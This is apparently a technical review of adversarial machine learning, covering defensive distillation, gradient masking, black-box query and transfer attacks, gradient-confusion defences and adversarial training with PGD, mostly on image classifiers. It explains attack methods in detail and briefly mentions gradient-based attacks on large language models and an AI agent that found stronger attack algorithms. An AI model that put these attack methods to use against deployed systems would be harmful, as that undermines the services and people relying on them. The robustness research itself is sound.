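The distilled loss is flat for almost 90% of the way to the boundary and then rises steeply. An attacker who computes the gradient at the picture gets zero, although an error lies 0.10 away, as far as in the ordinary model. The gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a point, so a point with a tiny gradient can still be close to an error. The distilled logit gap falls at a constant rate of 10,000 per unit of $x$, so an attacker can still find the direction by differentiating the logits instead of the loss.

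### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner broke the defence in July 2016 with a small fix to JSMA. JSMA has two versions, and both had failed on distilled networks. The version that uses probabilities failed because the derivatives of those probabilities had vanished. The version that uses logits failed because it gives equal importance to every logit, including those of classes the network has no chance of predicting. It may therefore reject a useful pixel because changing it also raises an irrelevant logit from −40 to −20, and distillation makes such irrelevant changes much larger.

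Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax, which brought the probabilities and their derivatives back to a normal size. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On a network distilled at $T = 100$, the repaired attack reached its target class for 96.4% of pictures, changing 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They noted that the comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

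A month later they published a more general attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), and it became known by their names. Like the 2013 attack by Szegedy and colleagues, it looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that gives a picture a chosen label $t$, by solving

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta) \quad \text{with all pixels between 0 and 1}$$

What is new is mostly in $f$, which measures how far the picture is from getting the label $t$:

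$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The inner part is the largest other logit minus the target's logit. It is positive when another class leads and zero when the target ties with it. The margin $\kappa$ sets the lead at which $f$ stops falling. With $\kappa = 0$, the attack looks for a picture that only just crosses the boundary, and with $\kappa = 20$, it looks for one in which the target's logit leads by 20.

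Since $f$ uses logits, saturation doesn't affect it. In the earlier toy model, the input $(0.8,\ 0.4)$ has logits of 2.0 and 1.6. With class 2 as the target, $f$ is 0.4 and its gradient is $(2,\ -3)$, so the attacker can reduce $f$ by lowering the first input and raising the second. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes $f$ 40 and its gradient $(200,\ -300)$, which points the same way.

The pixels also have to stay between 0 and 1. An attacker can clip them after every step, but clipping interferes with optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps. Carlini and Wagner instead introduced a new variable $w_i$ for each pixel and set

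$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

The right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1, so the attacker can change $w$ freely. This change of variables mattered less than the choice of the loss $f$, since clipping after each step gave similar results when $f$ was well chosen.

If the constant $c$ is too low, the attack stays near the original picture and fails. If it is too high, the attack reaches the wrong label but changes the picture more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner used a form of binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works. When comparing losses, they tried 20 values of $c$ for each picture and ran 10,000 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, for each value.

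That comparison covered seven candidates for $f$ on ordinary networks. On MNIST with random target classes, the attack always succeeded with the logit difference. Three candidates based on probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time when combined with the tanh variable. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, always succeeded, but its changes to the picture were about 25% larger. The gradient of an objective based on the target's probability averaged about $2^{-20}$ at the original picture and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. Ordinary networks therefore have a milder version of the same flat stretch, and no single value of $c$ suits both points.

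Two variants of the attack measure the change differently. The first limits the largest change to any pixel. It penalises only changes above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth whenever all the changes fall below it. The second limits the number of changed pixels. It runs the Euclidean version, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until the attack fails.

All three versions found an adversarial example for every picture they tried, on ordinary networks and on networks distilled at $T = 100$. The average sizes of the changes, with a random target class, were:

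| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to a pixel (ℓ∞) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That is fair for MNIST but slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, where the Euclidean and per-pixel changes needed to fool the network grew by about 80%. Even so, the per-pixel change needed after distillation was 0.023, or about 6/255, which is below the budget of 8/255 that later became standard. They also distilled MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found practically no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the size of the change needed. JSMA's success rate fell quickly over the same range, so raising the temperature had weakened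 that attack without making the networks more robust.

In exact arithmetic, a targeted attack should not have needed a new loss, because the derivative of $-\log p_t$ with respect to the target's logit is $p_t - 1$, which is close to −1 when $p_t$ is tiny. A program loses this derivative if it computes $p_t$ first, rounds it to zero and then takes the logarithm. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that simpler attacks from before Carlini and Wagner's also get past distillation, and argues that the defence inherently cannot stop targeted attacks.

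Saturation doesn't explain why distillation still protects the network when the attacker divides the logits by $T$ and then applies the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain this result. Distillation may therefore change the loss in some way besides its scale, but any such change did not stop the stronger attack.

### A name for the failure

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. One example is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture by finding the most similar stored one, so a very small change to the picture usually does not change the output.

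They also showed that distillation belongs in this category. The fast gradient sign method failed when they applied it directly to distilled MNIST networks. It succeeded at all three temperatures they tried (5, 10 and 100) when they computed the changes on a surrogate model trained to imitate the distilled network's labels. The surrogate had not been distilled, so it still had a usable gradient. Carlini and Wagner found the same weakness using adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified by a larger margin. When they set this margin, $\kappa$, to 40, practically all the examples also fooled the distilled network.

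A small gradient isn't enough to show masking, because a robust classifier can also have a nearly flat loss around a picture. The gradient is masked only if there is an error nearby that it fails to reveal. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) says that both distillation and early adversarial training mask gradients by accident, and suggests that training methods easily end up doing this when their only goal is to resist attacks. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, which fits the results above, since even ordinary networks have some of it.

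Gradient masking still appears in new settings. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that classifiers of marked ballots have zero gradients when they are fully confident, because of the limits of floating-point arithmetic. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes masking in heavily quantised networks, which round their internal values to save memory and computation. A rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its derivative is almost always zero.

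### The case for hiding the gradient

The defenders' reasoning was plausible, because an attacker without a gradient does not know which way to change the image, and guessing works poorly in 3,072 dimensions. Papernot and colleagues added that existing attacks were designed to be approximately optimal against any model. They saw no clear way for an attacker to exploit knowledge of the distillation, so they expected no arms race. They did warn that other attacks, including L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method, might still succeed.

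The weakest assumption was that the attacks were near-optimal. JSMA is a greedy procedure with a pixel limit, so its failure is little evidence that other searches would fail. Knowing about the distillation also helped attackers a great deal, because they could then divide the logits by $T$ before the softmax or use the logits directly.

A deeper mistake was to treat the gradient at the picture as a measure of sensitivity over the whole region the attacker can reach. In the one-input example, the slope at the picture is zero, but the loss is 100 at a distance of 0.11. Removing every derivative from the model, including those of the logits, would still not protect it, because an attacker can use a surrogate model to find directions in which to change the picture.

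Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, used a thought experiment to show that hiding the gradient leaves a classifier's errors in place. Suppose a classifier that answers "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" is changed to return only the word "airplane". Small changes to the picture now leave the answer unchanged, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But the classifier still labels as "cat" every picture it mistook for a cat before. To find such pictures, the attacker can train a similar model that does have a gradient and use that gradient instead.

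How much masking helps also depends on what the attack does with the gradient. *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that distillation made text classifiers only slightly more robust. The attack used the gradient only to rank words by importance and did not add it to the input, which the study suggests is one reason masking had so little effect.

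In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017), two of the defence's inventors, accepted that distillation had destroyed the gradients that attacks rely on instead of reducing the model's error, and they proposed a new version. It keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. The first network runs 20 times on each training picture with some of its units randomly switched off, and the variation in its logits measures how uncertain it is. The second network learns to put uncertain inputs into an extra "outlier" class. On MNIST, the second network's accuracy was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and it correctly classified or rejected many adversarial examples with small changes. For one range of margins, an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's still succeeded.

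To test for masking, Papernot and McDaniel attacked the new network directly and then through surrogates, some defended in the same way and some not. If the surrogate attacks had done much better than the direct ones, the network's own gradient would have been hiding errors. The two kinds had similar success rates, which counts against severe masking. However, the comparison would not reveal an error that both kinds of attack miss, and Papernot and McDaniel called their MNIST results preliminary.

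## Attacks without the target's gradient, 2016–2026

The surrogate attack that defeated defensive distillation was originally designed to fool online services, which answer queries but keep their weights private. An attacker can train a surrogate and use its gradient, estimate the target's gradient from the scores it returns, or follow the decision boundary using labels alone. These methods also work on a model whose weights are public but whose gradient is useless, so researchers use them to test for gradient masking.

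### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* considers an attacker who sees only predicted labels and has no large training set. The attack has four steps:

1. Collect a few examples, such as ten pictures of each digit.
2. Ask the target to label them, and train a surrogate on its answers.
3. For each picture, differentiate the surrogate's output for the label the target gave, and make a new picture by moving every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of the derivative's sign.
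4. Add the new pictures to the collection and return to step 2.

The collection doubles each round, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. The new pictures lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so they help locate the target's boundaries. Surrogates trained on pictures of random noise failed to learn.

The attacker then applies the fast gradient sign method to the surrogate and sends the altered images to the target. With ε = 0.3, a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits when the collection began with 150 MNIST test images. The rate was 78.72% when the collection began with 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, although that surrogate classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of altered digits after 800 queries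 each. These were easy targets, because their accuracy on clean digits was about 92% and the attacker was allowed large changes to each image, but the attack needed no knowledge of how either company had built its model.

### Why attacks transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived how much of an attack's effect survives the move from surrogate to target. Write $g$ for the target's input gradient and $\hat g$ for the surrogate's. Under an ℓ2 budget ε, the best linear step on the surrogate is $\varepsilon \hat g / \|\hat g\|$, and it changes the target's loss by about

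$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knows the target's own gradient gets $\varepsilon\|g\|$, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers. Even a poor surrogate can help a lot. With a cosine of 0.3, the loss rises about 20 times as fast as it does along a typical random direction in a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 dimensions.

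Transfer also depends on the surrogate's loss landscape. If it changes a lot when the surrogate trains on a different sample of data, the attack may find a peak in the loss that the target doesn't have. Demontis and colleagues tested this on MNIST 8s and 9s, with surrogates trained on separate pictures and no queries to the target. Strongly regularised surrogates generally transferred better than weakly regularised ones, even with a fifth of the training data. The cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients also correlated with how close the transfer attack came to the white-box error rate.

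Surrogates even worked against random forests, which are collections of decision trees and have no gradient. One tree labelled a digit by checking whether one pixel was above 0.002, so raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028 changed the label.

The formula fails for a masked target. If $g$ is zero, it predicts that no attack will raise the loss. But attacks computed on surrogates fooled distilled networks, whose loss rises steeply farther from the picture.

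Papernot and McDaniel compared direct and surrogate attacks on their extended distillation, and the same comparison can therefore reveal masking in other models. *Practical Black-Box Attacks* applied it to MNIST networks trained on fast-gradient examples. When training used a perturbation budget of 0.15 and the attack used 0.3, the fast gradient sign method fooled the network 10.12% of the time directly and 38.54% of the time through a surrogate. When training also used 0.3, the figures were 0.91% and 1.31%. The network trained with the smaller budget still made many errors that a single-step attack using its own gradient missed.

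A successful transfer attack shows that a defended model is vulnerable, but a failed one is not evidence of robustness, since the surrogate may simply have been too different from the target. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes a defended model that lost almost no accuracy to a transfer attack but fell to 0% accuracy under a better attack.

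### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns probabilities, an attacker can measure slopes directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used symmetric differences. To estimate the derivative with respect to input $i$, the attacker raises that input by a small amount $h$, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two losses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

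where $e_i$ is 1 at input $i$ and 0 elsewhere. This takes two queries per input, or 6,144 for one gradient of a CIFAR-10 picture. Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, has 268,203 inputs and needs 536,406 queries. At 20 milliseconds per query, a single gradient would take three hours, and an attack may need hundreds of them.

Chen and colleagues' attack estimates the derivatives for a small batch of pixels instead of the whole gradient, changes those pixels, and moves on to another batch, giving priority to pixels that seem important. On large images, it also searches over fewer variables than there are pixels. They report that it was about as effective as Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack.

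A cheaper method is to change all the inputs at once in random directions. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) uses natural evolution strategies (NES), which draws $n$ random vectors $u_i$ from a normal distribution and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L(x+\sigma u_i) - L(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the probe. Each term measures the slope along one random direction and adds that direction to the estimate in proportion. The attacker then takes a PGD step with $\hat g$ in place of the gradient. Fifty pairs cost 100 queries, however many pixels there are.

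The estimate is rough. Where the loss is nearly linear, its cosine with the true gradient is about $\sqrt{n/(d+n)}$ for $n$ random directions and $d$ inputs. For 50 directions in a CIFAR-10 picture, this is 0.13, nine times the cosine for a single random direction. With 6,144 queries, enough for one accurate estimate, random directions would give a cosine of only 0.71. Their advantage is that the attacker can use those queries to take 61 rough steps, and errors in different steps partly cancel.

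Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Uesato and colleagues used, is nearly the same method. Its random vectors contain only +1s and −1s, so every probe moves each input by the same amount. The toy model from the start shows how it works. At $(0.8,\ 0.4)$, the true gradient is $(-0.80,\ 1.20)$. Take a probe size of 0.1 and the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$:

| Direction | Loss after adding it | Loss after subtracting it | Slope | Slope × direction |
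|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.554 | 0.474 | 0.40 | (0.40, 0.40) |
| (1, −1) | 0.341 | 0.744 | −2.02 | (−2.02, 2.02) |

The average of the last column is $(-0.81,\ 1.21)$, which is almost exact because two directions are enough for two inputs.

### What SPSA exposed

An attack can find a slope even where the derivative is zero by probing the classifier, which means changing the input by a small finite amount and measuring the change in loss. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before classification. The derivative is then zero almost everywhere, but a probe that moves all 3,072 values by a few steps on the 0–255 scale pushes some of them across a rounding threshold, and the loss changes. When averaged over many probes, the stepped loss behaves much like a smooth slope.

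Uesato and colleagues used SPSA and, where the gradient was usable, PGD to attack several defences that had looked strong in their original evaluations. The accuracy of PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move a picture toward typical ones before classifying it, fell from 75% to below 10% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On ImageNet at 2/255, a defence that used a trained denoiser fell from 75% to 0%, and one that relied on randomness fell from 36% to below 1%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network stayed at about 47%.

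"Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks" defines a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between the model's true worst-case loss and the loss the attack finds. Nobody can compute the true loss, but any stronger attack gives a lower limit on the gap. For a new defence, the paper suggests asking whether the evaluation would detect adversarial examples if they existed, which is easier to reason about in advance than whether they exist.

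SPSA became a common check on new defences. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA, so SPSA was the weaker attack even with 40 steps and 8,192 probes per step. SPSA also did better than PGD on few individual images. This is good evidence against simple masking, but both attacks try to increase the same loss, so an obstacle in the loss surface that stops one may stop the other.

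Finite differences also fail on some flat stretches of the loss. In the one-input example of distillation, the label changes at 0.10, but in 32-bit arithmetic the loss is zero at the picture and at 0.05 on either side. Finite differences with a step of 0.05 therefore give a slope of zero, as backpropagation does. An attacker who sees only the saturated probabilities has to find the boundary another way.

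### Following the boundary with labels alone

An attacker who sees only the model's label can still tell which side of the decision boundary a picture is on. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2018) used this in the Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture that the model already gets wrong. This starting picture may be random noise. The attack repeatedly takes a random step that keeps the distance to the correctly classified original about the same, then a small step toward the original. It keeps the new picture if the model still labels it wrongly, and otherwise tries again. The altered picture gradually moves along the boundary toward the original.

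HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, replaces most of this random walk with an estimated direction. First, it finds the boundary by bisection. It tests the midpoint between a correctly classified picture and a misclassified one, keeps the half that contains the change of label, and repeats. Ten queries shrink the interval by a factor of about 1,000. Next, it sends $B$ randomly altered copies of the boundary picture and computes

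$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

where $\phi$ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. About half the copies fall on each side. The random parts of their directions tend to cancel, leaving an estimate of the direction that leads most directly into the misclassified region. The attack steps that way, returns to the boundary by bisecting toward the original picture, and repeats.

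If the decision boundary is flat and the picture lies exactly on it, 100 labels give a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.14 for CIFAR-10, slightly better than 50 pairs of scores give. In practice neither condition holds exactly, and finding the boundary takes extra queries. The saturation that distillation causes does not affect this method, because it uses only labels and not the size of the logits.

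### When the gradient points to no legal input

A neural text classifier turns each character or word into a list of numbers, and backpropagation gives a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a short step along that gradient leads to numbers that don't represent any character or word.

HotFlip, an attack that Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the gradient to rank replacements instead of moving along it. Represent each position by a vector with a 1 for the symbol that is there and a 0 for every other symbol. Replacing symbol $a$ with symbol $b$ at position $i$ changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the linear estimate of the rise in loss is

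$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,a}}$$

One pass of backpropagation gives all these derivatives, so the attacker can use it to rank all 6,900 possible single-character replacements in a text of 100 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols. The attacker makes the most promising change, or tries several in parallel, and computes the gradient again. HotFlip mainly targeted classifiers that read text character by character, where a changed letter often leaves the meaning clear. Changing a whole word is more likely to change the meaning, so the attacker has to restrict which words may replace which.

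The estimate follows the tangent to the loss at the current text, and a replacement word may be too far away for the tangent to be accurate. Suppose the loss along the line from one word to another is $0.5 + 0.4t - 0.6t^2$, with the old word at $t = 0$ and the new one at $t = 1$. The estimate predicts a rise of 0.4, but the loss falls by 0.2. An image attack handles curvature by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one, but there is no valid text halfway between two words. The attacker therefore has to run the model on the best-ranked candidates to see which ones raise the loss. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues judged gradient search over text still unreliable against large language models. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues used an AI agent to find substantially better attack algorithms for these models.

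### The case for misleading attackers who can only query

Hiding the gradient makes more sense for a service that never releases its weights. An attacker has to pay for each query, and thousands of similar queries may attract attention. Such a service can be safer in practice if it makes adversarial examples too expensive to find, even though they still exist.

The simplest way to hide the signal is to add noise. In the toy model, the loss differs by 0.008 between the two ends of a probe of size 0.01 along $(1, 1)$. If the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each answer, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.014, which hides the signal. An attacker who gets fresh noise for each query can average it away, but reducing the noise tenfold takes 100 times as many queries.

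A deterministic change to the scores leaves nothing to average away. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, proposed a defence of this kind. Score attacks usually try to reduce the margin $f$, the top class's probability minus the runner-up's. The defence returns altered probabilities, whose margin is $\tilde f$, and chooses them to minimise

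$$\nabla_x f \cdot \nabla_x \tilde f$$

so that the gradient an attacker recovers points as far as possible from the true one. The top label must stay the same, and the changes to the probabilities may add up to at most 0.5 before a final rescaling. Solving this exactly is difficult because the altered scores appear inside their own gradient, so the defence uses an approximation based on the derivatives of the original logits.

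Javeri and colleagues tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with at most 1,000 queries per picture and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps a change if the margin falls. SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient. The attacks succeeded on these shares of pictures:

| Defence | Square Attack, ℓ∞ | SignHunter, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% |
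| Noise added to the picture | 80.5% | 66.5% |
| Noise added to the logits | 64.1% | 38.8% |
| Logits multiplied by a random number | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| Scores altered to reverse local slopes (AAA) | 43.4% | 32.1% |
| Gradient confusion | 30.7% | 14.5% |

Gradient confusion did not reduce accuracy on clean pictures, but it increased computing time by about 15% and made the probabilities less useful to honest customers. On ImageNet, the changes to them added up to an average of 0.58 out of a possible 2, about twice as much as for AAA.

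Along ten Square Attack runs on CIFAR-10, the recovered gradient stayed about 25° to 28° from the true one on average. An attacker who knew this misleading gradient exactly and followed it would still reduce the true margin about 88% as fast as with the true gradient. The error affects random search more because random search makes a yes-or-no decision at every step. For small random changes, the chance of a wrong decision is the angle divided by 180°, or about 16% at 28°. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that the measured angles do not prove what caused the drop in successful attacks.

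The adaptive tests are the weakest part of the evaluation. They used two attacks on an ImageNet vision transformer defended by gradient confusion. One averaged ten answers to each query and succeeded 24.04% of the time, but averaging can't help against a defence that always gives the same answer. The other reversed direction when progress stalled and succeeded 30.12% of the time. The better of the two attacks reached 36.19% against random scaling and 40.53% against AAA, so gradient confusion did best in these tests. But the ordinary ℓ∞ Square Attack succeeded 33.83% of the time against gradient confusion on the same network, more often than either adaptive attack.

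These tests omit an obvious adaptive attack that uses only labels. The defence never changes the top label, so a label-only attacker faces the undefended classifier. The altered scores would have no effect on HopSkipJump or on a surrogate trained on the labels. Every adversarial example for the original classifier also still fools the defended service, so its white-box robust accuracy is unchanged. The defence only makes attacks harder for those who use scores and stop after 1,000 queries. That may be useful for a commercial service, as long as nobody mistakes the model for a robust one.

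### Robust models against black-box attacks

Adversarially trained models resist query attacks without hiding their gradients. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested black-box attacks on ImageNet models from the RobustBench leaderboard, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The best surrogate attacks succeeded about 90% of the time against an ordinary ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, but no attack succeeded more than 17% of the time against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Square Attack succeeded 8.65% of the time against Swin-L, the top-ranked model in the study, and SignFlip, which uses only labels, succeeded 1.65% of the time.

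Most of these attacks used ordinary networks as surrogates, a poor match for a robust target. BASES combines several surrogates and adjusts how much each one counts, based on the target's outputs. When Djilani and colleagues gave it robust surrogates, its success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, the best black-box result against that model. The same change lowered its success rate against the ordinary ResNet-50 from 81.08% to 17.94%. As Demontis and colleagues predicted, robust targets had gradients closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even across quite different architectures.

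The model ranked second combines a robust network with an ordinary one. Seven attacks that used ordinary surrogates fooled it more often than they fooled older, adversarially trained models. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network causes this weakness.

These figures are not directly comparable with those for gradient confusion, which was attacked with a budget about three times as large. A more informative comparison is with AutoAttack, a white-box attack that can use Swin-L's weights. It succeeded on 25.98% of pictures, about twice the best black-box result. Testing with black-box attacks alone would have made Swin-L look considerably more robust than it is, because its gradient led to errors that those attacks missed. With distilled networks, in contrast, attacks that used the network's own gradient missed errors that a surrogate could find.

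## Training against one-step and many-step attacks, 2017–2026

Adversarial training produced the networks that best resisted attacks in the tests above. But it can mask gradients, especially when the attack used in training searches the allowed region poorly.

### Training against a single step

The form of adversarial training that needs the least compute makes each training example with one gradient step. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined an Inception v3 trained this way on ImageNet with a budget of up to 16/256. The attack changed every pixel by the full budget to push the image towards the class the network gave the lowest probability. It raised an ordinary Inception v3's error rate from 22.0% to 69.6%, but the adversarially trained one's only to 26.6%.

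One-step adversarial training minimises the loss at the point where the single step lands. It can do this by making the loss low throughout the allowed region, as intended, or by curving the loss surface near each image so that the gradient leads the attack somewhere harmless. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum. It is possible because the same weights determine both the loss and the direction of the attack.

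An example with one input shows the trick. Let $t$ be the change to the input as a fraction of the budget, so that it runs from −1 to 1, and let the loss be

$$\ell(t) = 0.5 + 0.2t - 0.6t^3$$

With two classes, the predicted label changes where the loss passes 0.69. At the original picture ($t = 0$), the slope of the loss is 0.2, so the one-step attack moves to $t = 1$. The loss there is 0.1, so the adversarial example is easier to classify than the original. At $t = -1$ the loss is 0.9 and the network misclassifies the picture, but the network never trains on that point.

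The adversarially trained Inception v3 had a landscape like this. The one-step attack reached on average 7% of the loss that a many-step attack reached, compared with 19% on the ordinary network. The cosine between the one-step and many-step changes to the input fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient was longer on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 compared with 0.10) but pointed in a less useful direction, whereas in defensive distillation the gradient vanishes.

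One-step examples computed on the network were also weak against other networks. They gave an Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples computed on the ordinary Inception v3. The network therefore had not simply memorised what one-step examples look like.

### A random step first

If the misleading curvature is confined to the immediate surroundings of the picture, an attacker can step out of it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues' attack, R+FGSM, spends part of the budget, $\alpha$, on a random step and the rest on a gradient step:

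$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(u), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L)$$

where $u$ is a vector of normally distributed random numbers. With $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$ in the one-input example, the random step leads to $t = 0.5$ or $t = -0.5$. The slope is −0.25 at both points, so the gradient step goes left and ends at 0 or −1. Half of all attempts therefore find the error that the one-step attack always misses.

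On ImageNet at 16/256, using the least-likely-class version of each attack, the error rates were:

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on an Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The transfer attack did better than the direct one-step attack on the adversarially trained network, which is the usual sign of masking. The last two rows are more surprising. Both attacks use two steps, and on the ordinary network a first step along the gradient was better than a random one. On the adversarially trained network it was worse. (A second adversarially trained network, an Inception ResNet v2, did not show this reversal.)

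An MNIST network trained on R+FGSM examples classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step attack.

### Examples from other networks

For each batch of pictures, ensemble adversarial training computes the adversarial examples either on the network in training or on one of several other networks with fixed weights, chosen at random. Changes in the trained network's loss around a picture don't affect the examples computed on the other networks.

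An Inception v3 trained this way had an error rate of at most 33.4% across 20 transfer attacks, compared with 40.8% after ordinary one-step training. Its error rate on clean images rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. The one-step attack now reached 18% of the many-step loss, almost the same share as on an undefended network, so most of the masking was gone. An Inception ResNet v2 trained with the same method came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see the defences.

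However, white-box random-step and many-step attacks caused similar error rates on these networks and on the ones with masked gradients. Removing the masking had made the gradient informative again, but most of the errors attackers could find with it remained.

### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues started from a statement of what training should achieve. With weights $\theta$ and a set $S$ of allowed changes, they sought

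$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on whatever the attacker finds. If the inner maximum is small for a picture, no allowed change to that picture can fool the network. One-step training replaces the inner maximum with the result of a linear approximation, and at the degenerate minimum this result is small even though the true maximum is large.

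Their replacement for the single step was PGD. For each picture in a batch, training runs as follows:

1. Draw a starting change $\delta$ at random, with every component between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at $x + \delta$.
3. Add $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$ to $\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
4. Clip every component of $\delta$ back to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, and every pixel of $x + \delta$ to the range from 0 to 1.
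5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Hold $\delta$ fixed, compute the gradient of the loss at $x + \delta$ with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used 7 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3 on MNIST. With 7 attack steps, each batch needs eight backpropagation passes instead of the one in ordinary training, which is why later researchers kept returning to one-step attacks.

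In the one-input example, PGD started at the picture climbs to $t = 1/3$ and stops at a local maximum with a loss of 0.54, where the label is still correct. A start below $t = -1/3$ leads to the error at $t = -1$. A third of random starts lie there, so a single run succeeds one time in three, and twenty runs all fail only 0.03% of the time. This is why PGD uses a random start and is repeated in a test.

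### Danskin's theorem

The last step of the algorithm is less innocent than it looks. The worst change $\delta$ depends on the weights, yet the update treats it as a constant. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, gives conditions under which this is correct. Write $g(\theta,\delta)$ for the loss on one picture and $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in S} g(\theta,\delta)$. The theorem requires that $S$ be non-empty and compact (closed and bounded, as the usual budgets are), that $g$ be differentiable in $\theta$ for every $\delta$, and that this derivative be continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. Then the slope of $\phi$ in any direction $h$ is

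$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \sup_{\delta \in \delta^*(\theta)} h^T \nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta)$$

where $\delta^*(\theta)$ is the set of changes that reach the maximum. If there is only one such change, the gradient of $\phi$ is simply the gradient of $g$ at that change. Roughly, a small adjustment to the weights also moves the worst $\delta$ a little, but that movement has no first-order effect on the maximum.

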